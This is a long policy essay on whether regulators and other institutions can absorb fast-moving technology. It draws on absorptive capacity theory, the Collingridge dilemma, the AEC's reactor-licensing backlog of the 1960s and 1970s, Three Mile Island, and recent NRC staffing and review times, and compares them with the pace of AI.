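# Can institutions keep up with powerful new technology? Science, regulation and security from nuclear power to AI

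## What it takes for an institution to absorb new knowledge

Societies rely on a fairly small set of institutions to deal with new science and technology. Funding agencies choose which research to pay for, journals and conferences check the results, regulators license reactors and drugs before anyone may run or sell them, and security agencies look for discoveries that somebody could use to cause harm. Most of this work consists of people with the right training reading and judging what others have produced, which takes time. Sometimes the amount of reading rises sharply, as it did for American licensing staff during the reactor boom of the 1960s. AI is now causing such a rise in many fields at once. Management scholars and lawyers have studied, mostly separately, whether institutions keep up in such periods, and both have developed useful tools.

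An institution absorbs new knowledge by recognising it, understanding it, and then changing a decision, a rule or a practice because of it. An agency's staff may learn about a hazard by reading every paper on it, but the agency has not absorbed that knowledge if its rules stay the same.

An organisation's ability to do all this is its absorptive capacity. The idea goes back to Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), which defines it as a company's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argue mainly that this ability depends largely on what the company's people already know. Students who already knew the programming language Pascal, for example, learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students who learned LISP first, partly because they already understood the concepts. Similarly, they argue,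 a company that does its own research gains both the findings and staff who can follow other people's findings.

A firm can appoint one person, whom Cohen and Levinthal call a gatekeeper, to watch the field and report back, but this only works if colleagues know enough to understand the reports. It works worst when technology is changing fast and unpredictably, because nobody can say in advance which department will need a piece of news. The firm then does better to expose many employees to outside developments. Hiring experts is also slower than it looks, since much of an expert's usefulness depends on knowing the organisation's own routines and needs, which newcomers learn only by working there.

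The most pessimistic part of the theory is called lockout, and it can happen even if nobody makes a foolish decision. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field loses the ability to notice that the field has become important, so it sees no reason to start again. If it does notice, catching up costs more than it would have before, because the firm has less knowledge to build on.

It is unclear whether the theory applies to public bodies, because the evidence behind it concerns companies' research spending, and a company that fails to learn loses sales, while a regulator has no sales to lose. Harvey, Skelcher and colleagues (2010) used the theory to explain why some public organisations fail. They argued that in Britain, performance targets with severe penalties for missing them put some of the pressure on public bodies that markets put on firms. *Developing Absorptive Capacity Theory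 for Public Service Organizations* (Butler and Ferlie, 2019) followed an English police force and an education partnership as they designed and adopted a new project-management tool. It found that middle managers were pivotal because high-level politics restrained them less. The study covered only two agencies, and adopting a management tool is quite different from absorbing a new science. A review of work from 2010 to 2026, *Absorptive capacity in the public sector*, found that empirical research was still scarce.

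*Regulatory Capacity* (2026), from George Washington University, is the closest study to the present subject. It compares the American regulators of gene therapy with those of self-driving vehicles, and found that public bodies spend their own resources to make outsiders more competent, through what it calls "convening" and "seeding". A firm has little reason to educate its competitors, but a regulator's job is easier when applicants and outside experts are better informed. The other big difference is that a firm locked out of a technology can leave that market, while a regulator in the same position must still carry out its legal duties and makes worse decisions as a result.

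### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Even an agency full of experts has to work through laws and procedures. Technology tends to change faster than the laws and agencies that govern it, which is known as the pacing problem. Larry Downes described it in a 2009 book, *The Laws of Disruption*, and a "Pacing Project" at Arizona State University led to a volume of essays by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. In his chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, the law professor Marchant (2011) argues that the gap is widening because technology is accelerating while legislatures are deadlocked, agencies are becoming more rigid and courts move slowly. Some problems end up covered only by outdated rules, and others by no rules at all.

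One of Marchant's examples, which involves no exotic technology, is a US statute that tied the duty to clean up ozone pollution to the ozone standard of the day. The statute also required the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically to reflect new knowledge. But Congress made no provision for the duties to change with the standard, and once the agency updated it, enforcing the original duties to the letter would have been absurd. Marchant mostly proposes ways to make rules expire or adjust, such as sunset clauses, mandatory periodic reviews and faster rule-making.

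Even a very quick regulator would face a difficulty that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can still control a technology when it is new, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time they do, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design was easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen leaded petrol or smog. Once everyone could see these problems, whole economies had already grown up around the car as it was.

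Collingridge thought better forecasting was hopeless and advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick and cheap to find and fix. Croy has a good reply. Keeping a technology correctable costs money, and deciding how much to spend requires some idea of how bad the mistakes will be, which is the forecast Collingridge said nobody could make. Croy's solution is that ignorance comes in degrees, and that at least some of the options under development should be easy to reverse. Collingridge also wanted societies to keep several technical options open, for instance by preferring many small units to a few huge ones. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, think the many people who cite him neglect this advice.

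*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, argues that the dilemma is less disabling in practice than it sounds. New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways, such as smoke or toxic waste, that regulators know how to handle. Collingridge considered civil nuclear power the clearest case of his dilemma, but the article counts its safety record as a success because the danger is concentrated in a modest number of plants with competent operators and several layers of protection. The hard cases are technologies with diffuse, expansive and ill-defined capabilities, a description that fits general-purpose AI well.

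### People, money, authority, information and time

An office that must judge something new needs money, time, legal authority, access to information, and people who understand the subject. Having plenty of one does not make up for having none of another.

An institution needs skilled staff first, because its other resources are useless without them. Cary Coglianese argues in *Regulating New Tech* that regulators need to build up their staff even more than their technology. This is difficult for AI because private companies pay specialists far more than governments do. In a policy brief for Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, von Knebel warns of "informational capture", in which the companies become the only judges of what a regulator needs to know. This resembles regulatory capture, where an agency serves the industry it oversees instead of the public, but is less obvious.

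Institutions need money for those salaries, and in AI they need it for computing as well. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments set in motion at a summit in 2023, is the leading synthesis of the science. According to the report, a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Outside researchers cannot afford to rebuild such a model to check its developer's claims.

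An agency's legal authority over a new technology depends on whether the technology fits existing legal categories. *Regulatory Capacity* describes one technology that fit and one that did not. The Food and Drug Administration could handle gene therapies under a procedure it already had for experimental drugs. With self-driving cars, authority was split, because a federal agency sets safety standards for vehicles, the states license drivers, and a self-driving car is both vehicle and driver. An agency can therefore understand a technology fully and still have authority over only part of it.

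Institutions also need information about the technology. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers keep private much of what they know about their training data, problems during development and results on internal tests. The companies also run internal systems more capable than any available to the public, so an agency working from published material is studying an older generation. In *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, Nagar and Eaves (2026) write that the technical information reaching many governments may be months or even years behind.

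Time is the need that officials most easily underestimate, because a shortage of it builds up slowly and then all at once.

### How a backlog grows

A hypothetical office receives 100 cases a year, such as licence applications, bug reports or scientific papers, and decides 100. The number of cases it has to examine in a given period is its caseload, and those still awaiting a decision are its backlog. Arrivals then start to grow by 40% a year. Hiring and improvements increase the office's capacity by 10% a year, which is respectable for a public body.

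| Year | Cases arriving | Cases decided | Waiting at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 140 | 110 | 30 |
| 2 | 196 | 121 | 105 |
| 3 | 274 | 133 | 246 |

After one year the backlog is a minor problem. After three it holds about 246 cases, nearly two years of work at the current rate, even though the office is a third more productive than at the start. The backlog would keep growing even if arrivals levelled off at 274 a year in year three. The office would need eight more years of 10% growth before it decided as many cases in a year as it received, and by then the backlog would have passed 750.

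The office can hire more staff, charge fees, triage, ration, automate, simplify its rules or lower its standards. Most real offices try a mixture of these.

Even if hiring doubled the third year's capacity, the agency could make only 266 decisions in year four, when 384 cases arrive. That assumes the recruits are useful at once, which Cohen and Levinthal give good reason to doubt. User fees, which applicants pay to fund the agency examining them, make income rise with the caseload. But they also make the agency depend on the industry's money, and they do not increase the number of experts available to hire.

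Automated processing could in principle expand as fast as the work coming in, especially when AI is producing that work. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI’s Frontier* (2025) suggests using AI agents to speed up permits and licences, and the OECD's *AI in regulatory design and delivery* describes governments drafting regulations with language models. But someone still has to answer for the result, and if officials check every automated decision carefully, the backlog will build up at their review instead.

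Triage means examining the most important cases fully and the rest lightly or not at all. Say the office gives a full review to one case in five and a tenth of the usual effort to the others. The 274 arrivals of year three then take about as much work as 77 full reviews, well within its capacity of 133. No other response frees so much capacity so quickly. But the office must sort the cases before it has examined them, so a dangerous one that looks routine gets only a light review. Rationing limits how many cases each person or organisation may submit. It helps when a few submitters send many cases, but it does little when the growth comes from newcomers, and it turns away good work along with bad.

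Simpler rules and lower standards are hard to tell apart from outside because both speed up decisions. A rule is worth dropping if it took effort to apply and never caught a mistake. Standards have fallen if an office approves things it would once have rightly refused. The difference may only become visible years later, in accidents or retractions, and an office under pressure has a strong incentive to describe lower standards as simpler rules.

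### The speed of AI in 2026

A 40% growth rate is modest compared with some measurements of AI. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reported that people could solve all of the environments, while frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time, scored under 1%. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026). The 70.3% is the fairer comparison with March, and it is still a very large rise for eight months.

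One test is weak evidence about ordinary work, and researchers dispute whether AI will spread through the economy slowly or fast. But AI has also improved quickly on measures closer to real jobs. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. That roughly matches an earlier estimate by the evaluation group METR, cited by Nagar and Eaves, that the length of software tasks AI can handle, measured by how long they take a person, doubles every seven months. If a law takes three years to get from first draft to enforcement, at that rate AI will be able to handle tasks about 35 times longer by the time the law is enforced.

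Bengio and colleagues report this mismatch in governments. The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Some institutions struggle to build the technical capacity to engage with AI research, and others may not yet appreciate the scale of what is happening. Bengio and colleagues give an example much like Marchant's ozone story. Several governments decide which models need strict risk management by how much computing power went into training them. Developers have since learned to improve a model by giving it more computing power while it works out an answer, which a threshold on training does not count.

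Policymakers therefore face what the *International AI Safety Report* calls an "evidence dilemma": if they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for proof, they may leave people exposed. Collingridge described a similar dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before its effects are known. The car took decades to become both well understood and hard to control, and AI may do so within a single legislative term. China, the European Union and the United States have all begun measures to produce evidence sooner, including safety evaluations, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. When the report was written, the newer reporting rules were too recent to judge how useful they would be.

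## Reactor licensing in the United States, 1954 to 1979

In the 1960s, American nuclear regulators faced both a growing backlog and a shortage of evidence when electricity companies began ordering more and larger reactors than anyone had planned for. The regulator was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress had set up in 1946 to run a government monopoly on nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies in and gave the AEC three jobs: making nuclear weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), written by two historians employed by the AEC's successor, concludes that these jobs were incompatible within a single agency.

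The conflict appeared almost at once. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, an advanced reactor that makes new fuel as it runs, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, found too little information to show that the plant could run there safely. While the AEC was still considering the application, its chairman told Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the group settle the open questions before starting the reactor. One of the three said that waiting for assurance might delay a very important programme. Congress responded in 1957 by requiring public hearings and making the advisory committee review every application and publish its advice.

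AEC officials cared about safety, not least because they thought one bad accident could destroy the industry. But they worried at least as much about strict rules. One commissioner, Willard Libby, feared in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

### From application to operating licence

*Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) describes the licensing process as it stood in 1964. A utility first talked informally with AEC staff about possible sites, then applied for a construction permit. The application normally ran to several volumes, and its most important part was an analysis of possible accidents and the equipment that would prevent or contain them. The AEC's Division of Reactor Licensing examined the site and the design and sent the utility rounds of written questions. The advisory committee, which had up to fifteen part-time members, did its own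 review. A three-member board then held a public hearing, and the commissioners could review its decision.

A construction permit allowed the utility to build the plant but not run it. As the work neared completion, the utility submitted the finished design, and the staff and the advisory committee reviewed it again before the AEC granted an operating licence. At this stage the AEC held a hearing only if somebody contested the licence or the commissioners wanted one.

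Licensing had two steps so that construction could begin before engineers had answered every question. To get a construction permit, a utility had to give "reasonable assurance" that the plant could operate safely. It could leave a safety question open if it described a research programme reasonably designed to settle it before construction ended. Officials knew this was debatable, but they saw no other way to develop the technology quickly. The arrangement created a version of Collingridge's dilemma, because by the time the evidence was good, the utility had already paid for most of a power station.

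### The boom

General Electric set off the boom in 1963 by agreeing to build a complete plant, Oyster Creek in New Jersey, for a fixed price of $66 million. It expected to lose money. Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped. But they had convinced utilities that nuclear power could compete with coal, which was also under attack for polluting the air. Reactor orders rose from 4 in 1965 to 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, when reactors made up nearly half of the generating capacity that utilities bought.

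Reactors were also getting bigger through "design by extrapolation", in which engineers scaled up a working plant without waiting to see how intermediate sizes performed. In the late 1960s manufacturers were selling plants of 800 to 1,100 megawatts of electricity (MWe), but operating experience came from units of about 200 MWe or less. Oyster Creek, at 515 MWe, did not start up until 1969. By then the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger units, 28 of them in the 800 to 1,100 MWe range.

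Extrapolation was not obviously reckless, because it had seemed to work for coal plants since the early 1950s. But the biggest coal plants were starting to disappoint too. One utility executive had hoped the new machines would run like the old ones, but said "they sure as hell don't".

In June 1971 the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine how AEC staff handled applications. GAO found that the AEC had received an average of 4.3 applications a year in fiscal years 1960 to 1965 and 18.3 a year from 1966 to 1971. The staff did not grow significantly until fiscal 1967, a year after the surge began. In June 1971 the AEC had 48 applications pending and expected another 136 over the next six years. It was spending about $14 million a year on regulation, or 0.6% of its total appropriation of about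 $2.3 billion.

Sources differ on how far the staff fell behind. Walker and Wellock write that between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50% and its caseload by about 600%. GAO reports that the professional regulatory staff grew by 92% between fiscal 1967 and June 1971, and that the two divisions that did most of the reviewing grew by 171%. Neither source reconciles the numbers, but differences in what they counted and when probably explain most of the gap. GAO counted only professionals, gave separate figures for the busiest divisions, and continued its count for a year longer. Walker and Wellock's caseload figure also includes inspections of plants that already had permits, while GAO counted applications.

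The AEC was short of regulators as well as money. Qualified people were scarce, and from 1968 President Johnson and then President Nixon capped federal staff numbers, and staff growth nearly stopped. According to Walker, AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg appealed to Nixon in person for more regulators in 1969, with little success.

GAO published the licensing division's figures for how long technical reviews took. The times below run from the arrival of an application to the staff's public safety report.

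| Fiscal year | Construction permits issued | Average review (months) | Operating licences issued | Average review (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 8 | 7.7 | 2 | 10.5 |
| 1968 | 10 | 9.7 | 1 | 19.7 |
| 1969 | 12 | 11.5 | 1 | 23.0 |
| 1970 | 9 | 15.9 | 2 | 20.4 |
| 1971 | 6 | 16.2 | 5 | 21.3 |

The average construction-permit review took more than twice as long in 1971 as in 1967. Utilities waited longer than the review itself, because the public hearing came after the safety report. The trend for operating licences is much less clear, because the averages for most years are based on only one or two plants.

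The table also shows that the AEC issued 10 permits and licences in fiscal 1967 and 11 in fiscal 1971, although the divisions doing most of the reviewing had more than doubled in size. Larger plants took more work to review, and opponents were contesting more applications, but this was still a poor result for so much hiring.

### Where the time went

Utilities were furious. One executive called licensing "a modern day Spanish Inquisition" run by people with "no serious economic discipline". In 1968 a congressman suggested, half in jest, that the advisory committee be abolished, and his industry audience gave him a standing ovation.

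The AEC had tried to speed up licensing before the boom peaked. In 1965 it appointed a panel made up almost entirely of people who worked for or advised nuclear companies. The panel thought the time needed for a construction permit could fall from about a year to six months. It wanted the advisory committee to choose which plants to review and hearing boards to stop repeating the staff's technical work. The AEC adopted some of the panel's proposals, including clearer guidance on what applications should contain, but reviews kept getting longer.

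GAO found that much of the review time went to obtaining information that should have been in the application from the start. The AEC's staff took about five and a half months to send their first set of up to 177 questions. Reviewers estimated that 50% to 80% of those questions were requests for missing material. Applicants in the four cases GAO studied closely took about three months to reply. The AEC therefore didn't have a complete application until around eight months into a review, and the new material could force it to redo earlier work.

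The applicants and the AEC were both responsible for this. The AEC had instructed applicants in a guide to describe how they would fence and patrol a site, but its staff still had to ask all four applicants about it. But the AEC had no standard application form. In 1968 an official compiled the questions that the staff had asked 13 earlier applicants, which would have shown new ones what to expect. The AEC never distributed the list, partly because a private firm was planning to sell a similar one. Reviewers were still asking some of the same questions in 1971.

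The reviewers also lacked written instructions. They were experienced engineers, mostly from the nuclear industry, but each decided largely alone how deeply to check each system. New project leaders normally spent six months to a year working under a senior colleague, but two had full responsibility for an application within a month of being hired. Cohen and Levinthal described this problem with recruits. The newcomers understood reactors, but the AEC had not written down what it had learned about reviewing them.

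Managers knew about these problems. In 1967 they had created a new division to write safety standards, but by fiscal 1971 its professionals were spending only 20% of their time on standards and most of the rest helping with individual applications. An official there thought the AEC needed 66 more safety guides. One branch chief proposed a handbook for reviewers, and his superiors told him he could compile it when he found the time, but he never did. The licensing division had called a standard review plan a high priority in 1969, but the one person working on it had done very little for eight months.

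### The CHORDS project

The AEC's most ambitious attempt at a better method of reviewing applications was a computer system called CHORDS (Computer Handling of Reactor Data–Safety), a distant forerunner of today's AI tools for licensing. Licensing staff proposed it in March 1966, soon after applications began to surge. The computer would store the safety characteristics of every reactor the AEC had approved and the reasons for each approval. Reviewers could then see at once where a new design differed from earlier ones and concentrate on the differences, instead of comparing thick reports by hand.

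The project went wrong when the AEC chose who would do the work. The licensing division wanted to hire a commercial company, and warned that Oak Ridge, one of the AEC's national laboratories, did not understand how large the job was. But the licensing division had no money for the project and the reactor development division did, so the work went to Oak Ridge in January 1967. By October the laboratory had compiled enormous lists of reactor characteristics and was struggling to tell which ones mattered. The AEC later decided to limit the lists to about 10,000 items per reactor.

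An internal review in May 1968 concluded that only safety reviewers could say which data a safety review needed. Those reviewers were busy with applications. In July the licensing division proposed a plan to rescue the project for about $250,000, but GAO found no sign that the Director of Regulation ever acted on it. Oak Ridge's work ended in January 1969, and the whole project ended in June 1971. By then the AEC had spent about $1.1 million, and no reviewer had ever used the data.

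The head of the licensing division still thought such a system "absolutely necessary in the long run". He estimated that it would take three professionals and about $100,000 a year, out of an agency budget of $2.3 billion.

The managers had an understandable reason not to spare the three people. Taking them off applications would have made reviews faster some years later, but it would have delayed particular plants, whose owners would have complained to Congress. The managers faced the same choice every month and kept putting applications first. GAO also found no evidence that they had told the commissioners they needed extra staff to work on better methods. The AEC's Director of Regulation replied that the staff's first duty had been to review each plant thoroughly, and that rapid growth had made "some of the finer management improvements" harder. He accepted nearly all of GAO's recommendations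 and announced that the AEC would stop taking applications that were not reasonably complete.

### Needless delay and open questions

The utilities were right that much of the delay served no purpose, since asking one applicant after another the same question made nobody safer. But they also assumed that the plants were safe, and the AEC lacked the evidence to be sure of that. In February 1970, its reactor development division published a safety research plan that listed 139 unanswered questions, 44 of them in the most urgent category.

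Many of the questions concerned what would happen if a reactor lost its cooling water. The fuel goes on producing heat after a reactor shuts down, and without cooling it can melt. Experts had expected a small reactor's containment building to hold in the radioactive material even if the fuel melted. Larger reactors produce more of this heat, and manufacturers had not enlarged the buildings in proportion. A task force concluded in 1967 that a melting core could break through containment if the emergency cooling system failed. The safety of the new plants therefore depended heavily on their emergency cooling systems, which engineers had barely tested.

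The AEC was building a reactor in Idaho to test emergency cooling, but the work was chronically late, partly because the agency had moved money from safety research to its favourite project, the fast breeder. While preparing for those tests in late 1970 and early 1971, researchers heated a model core electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break, and injected emergency water. High steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break. The model core was only 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and the model differed from a real plant in other ways. Walker and Wellock nonetheless regard the result as troubling, because nobody had predicted it and it cast doubt on the calculations used in safety reviews.

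At first the AEC withheld the results even from its overseers in Congress. In June 1971 it issued interim rules that would force some plants to run at lower power. It had issued 45 construction permits in the previous five fiscal years. Hearings on the rules began in 1972. They took 135 days, filled more than 22,000 pages, and led to small but important changes.

Quicker permits would have committed utilities to even more plants before anyone saw these results. But it was an experiment in a research programme the AEC had badly underfunded, not the slow reviews, that uncovered the problem. GAO asked officials why none of the 139 questions had to be answered before a plant could operate. They replied that the AEC's safety margins were wide enough to cover the unknowns, but admitted that they had done no formal study to show this.

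The reviews could be superficial as well as slow. Two of four project leaders told GAO that they had sometimes adjusted the depth of a review to help an applicant keep to its schedule. The official in charge of reviewing sites and radiation hazards said his group had too few staff to examine some subjects as fully as he wanted. The group was relying on discussions with the applicant to review one unproven piece of equipment for treating radioactive waste. The head of licensing insisted no review had fallen below what safety required. That may be true, but the AEC kept too few records of what its reviewers had checked for an outsider to confirm it. Clear written standards would have helped make reviews faster and more thorough by telling applicants what to submit and reviewers what to look for.

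### Calvert Cliffs and the end of the AEC

Congress meanwhile gave the AEC more to review with the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in January 1970 and required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. The AEC, worried about longer delays, planned to rely on other agencies' environmental judgments and to consider environmental issues at hearings only if a party raised them. Environmentalists sued over its handling of Calvert Cliffs, a plant under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" of the law made a mockery of it. The AEC now had to assess every environmental effect of a plant for itself, which added greatly to its staff's work.

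A new chairman, James Schlesinger, took over that summer and decided not to appeal. In October he told a meeting of industry groups to stop expecting the AEC to fight their battles, because it was now a referee. This was a sharp break with the past, but many people already distrusted the agency. They had watched it dispute its responsibility for the hot water that plants discharged into rivers, and then handle the emergency-cooling results badly.

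Walker notes that AEC officials had been predicting since 1955 that separating promotion from regulation might be appropriate "in five or ten years". They argued that expertise was too scarce to divide between two agencies. This was a serious argument in the 1950s, when few people understood reactors, but it became less convincing as officials kept repeating it over the years.

Congress finally separated nuclear regulation from promotion because both sides of the nuclear debate wanted it. Critics thought the AEC could not police an industry it was promoting, and Nixon, facing the energy crisis of 1973 and 1974, hoped a specialised agency would license plants faster. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC and gave research and development to one new agency and regulation to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. The NRC did not have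 to promote nuclear power, but it inherited the AEC's licensing work and unanswered safety questions.

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape. The control room instruments were confusing, and the operators did not realise that the reactor was losing water. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators cut its flow to a trickle, and about half of the core melted.

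The containment building held, and fewer than 20 curies of radioactive iodine-131 escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor. Studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer that could be attributed to the accident. This supports the view that the regulators' insistence on several layers of protection had worked. But the AEC and the NRC had spent years preparing mainly for the sudden break of a large pipe, whereas this accident began with a minor mechanical fault that people made much worse.

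President Carter appointed a commission, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, to investigate the accident at Three Mile Island. Its report, *The Need for Change* (October 1979), described a similar incident in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. As at Three Mile Island, a relief valve had stuck open, and the operators had misread the signs and cut back the emergency cooling. The Davis-Besse reactor suffered no serious harm because it was running at only 9% of full power and the operators stopped the leak after about 20 minutes. The Three Mile Island reactor had been near full power, and its leak lasted more than two hours.

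Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had both investigated the Davis-Besse incident. More than a year before Three Mile Island, an engineer at the company warned colleagues in writing that the same sequence at full power could well uncover and damage the core. An NRC official also pointed out that operators might make this mistake. Despite these warnings, neither the company nor the NRC clearly warned the other plants.

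The Kemeny Commission thought the NRC was too preoccupied with licensing new plants to pay enough attention to the safety of those already running. It also found that the agency could put off a difficult problem by labelling it "generic", meaning common to many plants, so that no single licence had to wait for an answer. GAO had described much the same habit at the AEC seven years earlier. Splitting the AEC had removed the conflict of interest but had not changed the priority that managers gave to individual cases.

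The NRC then set up an office to collect and study reports of malfunctions at operating plants. Walker and Wellock call this a belated recognition that nobody had been doing so properly. The agency also tightened the training and testing of operators, studied how small failures could grow into large ones, and stationed at least two inspectors at each site.

Utilities also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. It sends teams of experienced staff, some from other utilities, to evaluate plants, and it circulates lessons from faults and accidents throughout the industry. A warning like the one from Davis-Besse could now reach every control room through INPO. INPO depends on the companies it evaluates and keeps its evaluations confidential, which would normally be reasons to distrust them. But every utility has a strong reason to want honest evaluations of the others,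 since an accident at one plant damages them all.

The NRC stopped issuing operating licences after the accident and granted the next full-power one in August 1980. Over the following nine years it licensed more than 40 others, most of them for reactors that had held construction permits since the mid-1970s. But utilities had ordered no new plants since 1978 and were cancelling many of their earlier orders. The NRC had time to improve its methods largely because it was no longer receiving new applications.

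## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2024

The NRC has prepared for a revival of reactor building before. Congress created tax incentives for nuclear power in 2005, and by 2011 the agency had grown from 3,100 staff to nearly 4,000, as Government Executive (2017) reported. Cheap natural gas and the Fukushima accident in Japan then changed the outlook for new reactors, and most of the applications the NRC had hired staff to review never came.

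The NRC now expects another wave of applications, mainly for advanced reactors, many of which are small or use a coolant other than ordinary water. It is losing staff as the work arrives but has been finishing reviews ahead of schedule, whereas reviews at the AEC slowed even as its reviewing divisions more than doubled in size.

### The ADVANCE Act and Executive Order 14300

The ADVANCE Act (Accelerating Deployment of Versatile, Advanced Nuclear for Clean Energy Act) became law in July 2024. It requires the NRC to review applications efficiently, predictably and on time, and gives it new powers to hire and pay staff. The act also lowers fees for companies developing advanced reactors. Since October 2025 they have paid $148 an hour for some of the NRC's work instead of the usual $318, according to the NRC's web page *Licensing Efficiencies* (last updated December 2025).

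Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, is much more prescriptive. It gives the NRC at most 18 months to reach a final decision on an application to build and run a new reactor of any type, and 12 months to decide whether an existing one may run for longer. According to *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025), from the NRC's internal watchdog, the order also requires the NRC to cut its staff, although its licensing teams may grow, and to reduce its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum the law allows. The NRC must also enforce the deadlines by capping its fees, so that extra hours on a difficult application bring in no extra money.

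The order called for the new rules to be final within 18 months, by November 2026. In September the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the overhaul would run "well into next year", as Murphy (2026) reported in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*. The NRC has proposed narrower environmental reviews and changes to a radiation protection rule, and it plans separate rules for very small, factory-built reactors. Nieh said the agency was getting closer to the 18-month target but would take longer over an application if safety required it.

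A separate order from February 2025 makes the NRC submit its rules to the White House for review. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, argued that Trump's orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the agency. Nieh rejected this and said the NRC still makes its own regulatory decisions. Both could be right, since the commissioners can decide every application themselves while applying rules the White House has shaped.

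### Five hundred fewer staff

The Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Power*, from September 2026, found that the NRC had lost a net total of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. Commissioner Bradley Crowell had told senators in May that the NRC had lost 510 people in the previous 16 months and hired 59. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* also quoted him describing those who had left as "the very senior, most experienced folks". The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that supports nuclear power, puts the staff at roughly 2,800 at the start of 2025, so it shrank by about a sixth in those 16 months.

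Even before the executive order, the NRC was struggling to hire and keep the people it needed to license advanced reactors, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2023). An Inspector General's audit, described in FEDweek's *NRC Policies Aid Retention, but Long Process Hampers Recruitment, Says Report*, found that a third of employees were already eligible to retire, double the government average. Losing them hurts the agency because they know both reactors and how the agency reviews them.

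The ADVANCE Act let the NRC hire people directly, without the usual federal procedure, pay them more flexibly, and give bonuses. By July 2026 the agency had used only the bonuses, paying $335,000 to 18 people. Officials told GAO that they had been busy with a reorganisation and first wanted to work out which staff they needed. The planning tool for this had been delayed several times, and they now expected it in the last quarter of 2026. The NRC had also been under a hiring freeze. At an NRC meeting in June 2025, managers reported that they had advertised three vacancies.

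Two years is a long time to spend counting vacancies while experienced people retire, even if it makes sense to count them before filling them. GAO also found that the NRC had no measures for judging whether the new powers would work. A separate GAO letter, *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), reported that the NRC had carried out none of the nine recommendations GAO had marked as priorities a year earlier.

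The White House has proposed further cuts in its 2027 budget. According to FedScoop, the proposal would reduce the NRC's funding by 8.1% and its workforce by 196 posts, or 7%. The Inspector General's office would lose 24.2% of its funding.

### Reviews that finished early

The NRC publishes its planned and actual review times for recent projects. The last column shows how far each review's use of resources fell below the agency's estimate.

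| Review | Planned (months) | Actual (months) | Resources below estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos Hermes 1, construction permit | 21 | 18 | 6% |
| Kairos Hermes 2, construction permit | 14 | 10 | 43% |
| Abilene Christian University research reactor, construction permit | 22 | 21 | 13% |
| Columbia-class propulsion plant, safety review | 14 | 10 | 29% |
| NuScale US460, design approval | 24 | 22 | 8% |
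| TerraPower Kemmerer 1, construction permit | 27 | 18 | 11% |

All six reviews finished ahead of schedule, but the NRC set the schedules, and an agency can beat a cautious estimate without becoming any faster. The most impressive result is Kemmerer, a 345-megawatt plant in Wyoming with a reactor cooled by liquid sodium. According to the NRC's announcement of the permit (2026), it is the first commercial reactor approved for construction in nearly a decade, and the first in more than 40 years not cooled by ordinary water.

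TerraPower applied for a permit in March 2024, and the NRC accepted the application for review that May. The agency expected its safety evaluation to take 27 months, until August 2026, but finished it in about 18, on December 1, 2025. The commissioners then held a shortened hearing and approved the permit on March 4, 2026.

The review took a third less time than planned but used only 11% fewer resources, so the NRC put about a third more effort into each month than it had intended. Most of the time saved came from concentrating the work rather than reducing it.

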